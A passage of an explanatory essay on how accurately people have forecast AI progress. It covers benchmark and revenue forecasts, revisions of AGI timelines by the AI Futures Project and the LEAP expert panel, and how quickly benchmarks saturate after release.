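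Outside the benchmarks, the survey's biggest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey giving forecasters an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters had assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

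The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence and came third in the survey, had similar results. Cotra's forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and the revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. Planned Obsolescence notes that this is the reverse of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. It is also nearly the reverse of the earlier Metaculus results.

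### Early results for 2026

Most forecasts for 2026 don't resolve until 31 December, but some have already failed or come true. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year looked too low by early March. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours, citing the very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 and the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks in the test suite that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

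In January, Cotra had also given AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five others. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored these forecasts in mid-August, with help from two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a typical ten-year-old would. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad, including on the hardest problem, which none of them had solved in 2025. AI could probably make a simple two-hour visual novel. It was doubtful whether AI could organise a children's party, and nobody had seen one organise a wedding.

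Writing a publishable mathematics paper was the only one of the harder tasks that AI had arguably done. Several people objected that AI could find the proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper.

Cotra concluded, more from impression than measurement, that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of successes was closer to the forecast. The probabilities implied about five by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace, and AI had achieved three or four by then. Mathematics was clearly ahead of schedule, but logistics and video were roughly on time.

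Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a benchmark of prediction questions by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

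*The copier line* (2026) reports a serious objection from Good Judgment, that the human scores behind that announcement came from a single round in July 2024, while the machines kept improving. A more recent comparison gives a similar result, though. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI hasn't clearly beaten the best humans yet, but it has nearly caught up, well before the earliest of the three dates.

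### Why forecasters missed

Many forecasters didn't look closely at the trend. The few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts in the 2025 survey often wrote that the tasks were hard, without quantifying the difficulty or extrapolating from existing scores. Some also expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

In the 2022 tournament, neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The whole group's combined forecasts were much better than those of individuals, but they didn't clearly beat the rule either. This comparison covers all 38 questions, and many were about things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, which makes the rule look somewhat better than it is.

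Forecasters also sometimes missed the latest data point. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt points out that the superforecasters hadn't taken account of Minerva, which had already reached 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

A task's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to how long AI will take to learn it. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, so a machine that scored 7% seemed very far from a high score. In 2022 Steinhardt looked at the kinds of mistakes Minerva was making. About 30% of its remaining errors were calculation errors, which looked fairly easy to fix. Examining the mistakes led to a much better forecast than considering how impressive a high score would be.

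For MATH, however, extending the trend in 2021 would also have produced a low forecast, because the benchmark's creators had reported that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". Minerva did well largely because of changes in method. It wrote out its reasoning and was trained on far more mathematics. Its developers also took the most common answer from many attempts, which alone added almost 17 points.

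Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Those who argued for low figures wrote that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that faster growth couldn't last. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence predicted that a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expect spending to stay flat will also expect slower progress in the capabilities it pays for.

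Many of these choices reflected a disagreement about which part of the past to learn from. Hadshar describes some tournament participants who extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, and others who pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had come to nothing. The second group's argument was sensible, but it led them to inaccurate forecasts on these benchmarks.

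### Have the errors shrunk?

A rough way to compare the contests is to divide the median predicted rise in scores by the actual rise. For the year to June 2022, Hypermind's forecasters predicted 13% of the rise on MATH and a little over half of that on MMLU. For Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts, the figures were 118% on MATH and 77% on MMLU. In the 2025 survey, they were 57% on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, 94% on RE-Bench, 98% on FrontierMath and 127% on SWE-bench Verified.

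Forecasts of benchmark scores have become much more accurate, and most of the improvement came soon after the shock of 2022. It is less clear how much of the improvement reflects learning, because the participants in the 2025 survey were enthusiasts who expected human-level AI within a few years, and nobody asked a comparable group in 2021. The superforecasters who did worst in 2022 might still have been too cautious in 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public again underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

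The accurate forecasts for 2025 don't show that progress was steady that year, either, because a forecaster can also be accurate by correctly predicting an acceleration. Some participants predicted large gains on SWE-bench Verified because they thought the new reasoning models would be good at it.

Extending a trend works only while the trend lasts, and a change in its slope is hard to see at first. Suppose a time horizon has been doubling every seven months and starts doubling every four. Four months later, it is only about 35% higher than the old trend would predict, which is well within the uncertainty of the measurements. After a year, it is nearly two and a half times what the old trend would predict. A forecaster who follows the data closely could therefore still make a one-year forecast that is far too low.

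In March 2025 Todd projected where AI would be by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and the figures proved too low. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of its forecasters, who already expected very rapid progress, cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had kept to the faster trend since 2024.

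Other forecasters seem to have stayed with the older trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That works out to one doubling every seven months, the average pace since 2019. At the AI Futures Project's faster rates, the horizon would reach 5.5 to 6.4 hours.

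## Which predictions came too early, and what do revised forecasts show?

Most of the forecasters in those contests expected too little of AI, but other people, starting with the founders of the field, have expected far too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had got this wrong.

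Simon and Newell picked tasks that computers eventually mastered. But a program that plays passable chess provides very little evidence about how long it will take to automate all human work.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, AI helps to read many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about reading images and that he got the timing wrong.

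Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened. Musk was right that cars could drive with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo opened a driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But at the end of 2024, driverless cars provided only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips.

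In both cases, the technology more or less worked long before it replaced anyone. Radiologists do more than read scans, and a car that can handle 99% of a journey still needs a driver for the rest.

Recent statements by company heads are harder to grade. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. That prediction was too early for the software industry as a whole, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic also told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027.

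Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected it to be clear by the middle of 2027 that the prediction was wrong. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Redwood, an AI safety research group, still expected a lot of progress by early 2027, including AI that succeeds more often than not at tasks that take a research engineer a full day. It also complained that Anthropic hadn't said how likely its prediction was. Without a probability, readers can't tell from a miss whether Anthropic was overconfident or unlucky.

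### Always twenty years away?

A list of famous failures proves little by itself, because people remember the predictions that turned out to be silly. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to be more systematic by collecting 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from old predictions that had already failed.

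Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to how they had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and both agreed. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that a misunderstanding of the coded data led to the flawed conclusion, and that Grace could find it only because they had published the data. The correction removes one of the better-known reasons for ignoring expert forecasts, though it doesn't show that experts forecast well.

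AI Impacts judges that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative. It finds two plausible reasons why they tend to be too early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. A poll from the early 1970s supports this. Donald Michie asked several dozen computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive, and most thought it wouldn't come before 2014, so they were not too early, unlike the enthusiasts who volunteered dates that proved far too early. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole poll as one prediction alongside those volunteered dates.

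*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) asks whether the recent shortening of expert timelines reflects real evidence or just the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The surveys of researchers fit that habit poorly, because it would have kept the distance roughly constant. Their combined forecast for machines that outdo people at every task fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

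Careful calculations have produced some dates that were too early and others that now look too late. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and her median date was 2050.

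Cotra predicted the growth in spending well but assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was closer to 200%, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a reader quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. Over five years, efficiency grows about 4-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

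The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The group has since published every change of mind and the reasons for it, which few other forecasters do.

Its forecasts use several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

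*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI back to 2018 and those of his colleague Eli Lifland back to 2021. The April 2026 row is based on the group's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
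| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the mode (the single most likely year) of both authors' forecasts, but not the median of either. A long tail of late dates makes a forecast's median later than its mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 while the team was writing, and that they kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

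Many reporters missed the distinction. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with autonomous coding moving from 2027 into the 2030s. The group objected that this compared its earlier modal forecast with the output of a new model run on Lifland's more cautious settings. Both forecasters did push their dates back during 2025, Kokotajlo by nearly three years and Lifland by about four. But Lifland's reasons included both evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down and corrections to the group's own model, which aren't new evidence about AI.

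The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was new time-horizon measurements from METR. The AI Futures Project also cited the rapidly growing revenue of coding agents and the fact that some researchers at AI companies were standing by their very early dates.

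One reason was a judgement call by Kokotajlo, who was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecast dates for an Automated Coder only slightly.

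| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The methods changed more than the dates. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so the group now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies. A simple version of the calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady pace:

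months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study had found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

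Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But the same person chose the settings for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already thought. It also makes explicit that the forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, which some of the forecasters hadn't been assuming before. Part of the small shift may therefore come from a change in what they were forecasting.

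The group also compares events with its scenario. By August it estimated that AI was advancing 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in its earlier grading. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the earlier figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, and that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17% of its predicted level. The group's side replied that company revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Both points are fair, but uplift is more central because the scenario's plot depends on it.

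By November, METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

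They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These results are less independent than they look, because much of the evidence comes from one company. METR was also unsure of its estimate and would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, which would make AI's share a factor of only about 1.2.

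The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were correcting an old mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If so, the November jump came partly from forecasters reacting late, and not only from AI progress that autumn.

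### Asking the same people again

When two surveys question different people, their forecasts can differ even if nobody has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. Since June 2025, it has sent monthly questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

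Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the experts were very unsure and also disagreed with each other. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty and about half from their disagreement. The vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

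The first version of that report wrongly said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and the claim was widely quoted. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, showed why the two differ.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". Respondents probably mixed the questions up too, and at least one superforecaster admitted it. The institute corrected the wording and argued, reasonably, that its main findings rest on many other questions. It had asked about the panel's verdict because it wanted an answer it could score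 later, but nobody can now recover what the experts believed about rapid progress from their answers to this question.

In spring 2026 LEAP asked again, as it had in its first survey, how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

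The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. Together, these forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must beat nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

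Forecasts of METR's time horizon were tested sooner. For the end of 2026, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours at an 80% success rate, the experts 3.4 and the public 3. All three forecasts were at least double April's figure of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already more than the public had forecast for December.

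The experts also gave even odds that the same measure would reach eight hours by 2030, which fits oddly with their shorter-range forecast. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings, so their median forecasts imply slightly more than one doubling in eight months, then about the same again over three years or more. The experts probably answered the two questions separately and never compared them, though they may have expected a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters' date of 2028 fits better with their own forecast for 2026.

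### What does a change of mind prove?

Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance today, but is sure they will say 50% next year, already has a reason to say 50% now. The forecast may still move a lot, and could be equally likely to rise to 60% or fall to 20%, because those average 40%.

Expected dates behave slightly differently from probabilities, because a good forecaster's expected date should tend to drift later as long as the milestone hasn't arrived. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035. If 2026 passes without AGI, only the later years remain, and their average is half a year later than before. Modest shifts to later dates, like those of 2025, are therefore fairly unremarkable, while a long run of shifts to earlier dates needs more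 explanation.

Lifland had such a run, with five successive revisions that brought the forecast forward from 2060 (made in 2021) to 2031 (made in April 2025). If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, five in a row towards earlier dates would have had a 1 in 32 chance. The first forecast was probably far too late. Based on Lifland's own notes, one reason seems to be that Lifland discounted short timelines in 2021, believing that people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. A year later, Lifland also admitted to having badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

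Counting how often forecasts move earlier or later can mislead, though. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a breakthrough this year might expect to move the predicted date nine years earlier if it happens and one year later if it doesn't. The expected change is zero, yet this forecaster will usually move the date later. The AI Futures Project's small delays in 2025 and large jump in November 2026 could fit that pattern, and wouldn't by themselves show bias in either direction.

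Several forecasters moving together also don't provide several independent pieces of evidence, because they influence one another. Lifland attributes one shift, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved to later dates in February 2025, after hearing an argument that Lifland was helping to develop, and again in August 2025, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) records that Greenblatt had also moved away from very early dates. He then reversed course at about the same time as the others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives one reason. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but it turned out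 to be about 20 times as long.

That finding is evidence about AI, and it would be just as strong if only one person had changed a forecast because of it. Similarly, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters all moved their estimates to 2027 in November, most were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement adds very little to the evidence in that report.

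## Are benchmarks being solved sooner after they appear?

Forecasts are an indirect guide to how fast AI improves. A more direct measure is the time from a benchmark's release until an AI system matches human performance on it. If that time has fallen from decades to months, AI progress has accelerated in one sense.

The best-known evidence is a chart that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published in *Dynabench*. Each line shows scores on one benchmark rising from the first result towards human level. The lines for old tests of handwriting and speech recognition rise slowly, while those for newer language tests are nearly vertical. Kiela and colleagues wrote that AI used to take decades to beat people on a benchmark but by then routinely took a few years. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* added newer tests in 2023, and Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various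 capabilities relative to human performance* has a version with 12 tests.

To fit such different tests on one chart, its makers rescaled every score:

height = (score − human score) / |first score − human score|

The first score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line starts at −1 for that score and reaches 0 at human level, so the climb to human level has the same height on the chart whatever the size of the original gap. That gap was half a percentage point on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, and 46 points on the exam questions of MMLU.

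### The waits, in months

The table below uses dates and unscaled scores instead. A test counts as passed when a published score, by any method, first reaches the human baseline usually quoted for it.

| Benchmark | Released | First score | Human baseline | Passed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone speech) | 1992 | – | 94.1% | October 2016 | 24 years |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1998 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 2012 | 14 years |
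| ImageNet (photographs) | June 2009 | 72% (2010) | 94.9% | February 2015 | 68 months |
| SQuAD 1.1 (reading) | June 2016 | 40% | 82.3% | January 2018 | 19 months |
| GLUE (language tasks) | April 2018 | 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE (harder language tasks) | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 months |
| MMLU (exam questions) | September 2020 | 44% | 89.8% | December 2023 | 39 months |
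| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | November 2023 | 39% | 81.2% | December 2024 | 13 months |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | April 2024 | 12% | 72.4% | December 2025 | 20 months |

The time between a test's release and AI passing it fell sharply, but had stopped falling by about 2018. The six tests released since 2016 lasted 19, 14, 20, 39, 13 and 20 months, which shows no trend. The table also makes recent tests look shorter-lived than they are, because it can include a test from 2024 only if AI passed it within two and a half years.

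"Decades" also depends mostly on Switchboard. *Dynatask* (2022), a later paper about the same benchmarking platform, says that Switchboard, MNIST and ImageNet took "several years" to saturate and that SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE took about a year. Contextual AI says models solved SuperGLUE even faster than GLUE, but they took six months longer to match human performance on it. Contextual AI also found that the lines for the next generation of language tests were slightly less steep. It attributes this to the tests being much harder and to researchers starting to give models the questions with few or no worked examples, instead of first training them on the task.

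The human baselines are also imprecise. Students' scores on the MATH benchmark varied widely, and AI passed the weakest student within 16 months of the test's release but took more than three years to pass the strongest. GPQA's Diamond set consists largely of questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had not, so its expert baseline is higher than the 65% that experts scored on the full test. On OSWorld, AI passed the human score by a fraction of a point, after the maintainers had changed most of the tasks.

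### Tests with no human score to pass

Some of the most closely watched recent benchmarks can't go in the table, because nobody has a comparable human score for them.

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that performance on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. These figures seem to be percentages of an assumed human level. The chapter's best raw score, with every model running in the same software, is 76.8%.

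FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, can take a mathematician days. The best score on them rose from near zero to 31.3% by the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then reached 88% in mid-2026, on a revised version of the test. It scored 87% on the three easier tiers, so its results no longer reflected how mathematicians had ranked the problems by difficulty.

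Humanity's Last Exam was supposed to remain unsolved longer than any of these benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025, with 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 experts. Scale Labs describes it as designed to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI. The best score was 8% at release and 38.3% by the end of 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 74.2% for that model in November 2026.

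The model that scored 74.2% had tools such as web search, while the one that scored 8% did not. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* lists Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Fable 5, as 56.8% without tools and 64.5% with them. If tools still add about 8 points, the like-for-like rise in 22 months was closer to 58 points than 66, which is still very large.

Humanity's Last Exam isn't saturated after nearly two years. On Anthropic's page, three other leading models score 67.7%, 65.6% and 57.2%, so the exam still separates them. Stanford HAI cites the first year of the climb in scores as evidence that tests meant to be challenging for years now saturate "in months". It also says that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years", which fits the exam's dates better.

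### A short life can mean an easy start

As in the S-curve example, a test can be solved sooner simply because its designers released it closer to what AI could already do. The gap between a test's difficulty and AI's ability at release has varied greatly.

Switchboard, a speech recognition benchmark, was almost twenty years old when deep neural networks brought large gains in the field around 2011. Five years later, a Microsoft system using them matched professional transcribers. In 2012, a neural network cut the error rate in the annual ImageNet contest from 26% to 15%, and AI passed the human baseline less than three years later.

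The 2018 GLUE paper said that solving the benchmark was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". That was probably true, but six months later Google released BERT, a language model that was much better at this kind of transfer (learning from general text, then adapting to a task). By this reckoning, most of the 24 years it took to solve Switchboard were spent waiting for an idea, while hardly any of GLUE's 14 months were. Comparing the two periods therefore doesn't help much in judging whether progress after the idea arrived was faster in 2018 than in 2011.

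Starting scores matter for the same reason. Scores started 17 points below the human baseline on GLUE and 60 points below it on OSWorld, yet OSWorld took only six months longer to solve.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmark designers used to collect questions that seemed to test an ability and then see how well machines did, but many now try the questions on models before choosing which to include. According to Epoch AI, only questions that leading models got wrong went on to human review for Humanity's Last Exam. Scale Labs says the organisers later removed questions that models with web search could answer easily, and replaced some of them from a reserve.

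This kind of selection can change a starting score a lot. Kiela and colleagues describe a test called ANLI, in which people wrote questions specifically to fool a model. It used an existing task, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. The best models scored above 90% on an ordinary test of this task but no more than 50% on ANLI's later rounds. The gap came from how the questions were chosen, since the models hadn't become any worse at the task.

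Benchmark designers are therefore partly responsible for low scores at launch and for some of the steep climb afterwards. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions has 100 at each of ten levels of difficulty, and a model can answer everything up to level 4. Suppose also that models master one more level each year.

| Years after release | All 1,000 questions | Only the 600 the first model failed |
|---|---|---|
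| 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

On the filtered test, AI seems to go from a very low score to a perfect one in six years, while on the unfiltered test it starts with a decent score and improves gradually. The underlying progress is identical, and AI reaches a perfect score on both tests on the same day, because removing easy questions doesn't add any hard ones.

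To make a test last longer, designers have to replace the easy questions with ones well beyond current models. Filtering out the questions that current models can answer doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining ones may be only slightly too hard. If most of them are, the next generation of models will answer many of them. Some questions will also remain because of quirks in the models used for filtering, and a different model may get those right without being more capable.

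Kiela and colleagues hoped that benchmarks would last longer if their questions were written to fool the best models, and in 2023 Contextual AI reported that the group's benchmarks were still far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues found that tests written by experts were less saturated than others of the same age. One of their examples of a durable test was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of 97.5% on the original version in mid-2026.

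### The tests that people stop watching

A chart of solved benchmarks leaves out the unsolved ones, and AI still does badly on some of these. Stanford HAI reports that people read the time correctly from about 90% of the analogue clocks in the ClockBench test. The best model in March 2026 managed 50.6%. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Few people cite either result as a measure of how quickly AI is advancing, and a company announcing a new model has little reason to include a test on which it does badly.

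Samples of benchmarks can also leave out old ones that saturated and fell out of use. In a sample of 60, Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were already saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The gap should be much larger if all benchmarks take about equally long to saturate. Its small size is weak evidence that newer ones saturate sooner, though, because the study included only benchmarks with reasonably up-to-date leaderboards, and most had to appear in at least five developers' reports. These criteria exclude old benchmarks that are no longer used. The difference between the age groups also wasn't statistically significant.

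Faulty questions distort benchmark lifetimes in the opposite direction, by making a test look unsolved when AI has largely mastered it. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a score of 94% on GPQA Diamond and notes that Anthropic considers the test saturated. The record at the end of 2025 was 93%. If "solved" is defined as 95%, the test could remain unsolved because its answer key marks some correct answers as wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks models failed most often had checks that rejected working code.

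It is hard to say how common such faults are. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates of up to 42% on widely used tests, but its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be bad. The rate for a whole test could therefore be far lower.

A later version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) cites an estimate that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If that rate applied to every subject, a system that was always right would score about 70%. Fable 5.2 already scores higher than that. Either the other subjects have fewer wrong answers, or the organisers have fixed some of the errors, or the model sometimes gives the same wrong answers as the key.

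### Two ways to start the clock

ARC-AGI shows how much the measured time to solve a benchmark depends on when the timing begins. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind. The table gives times for both benchmarks, measured from release and from the first score above 10% by a general-purpose language model.

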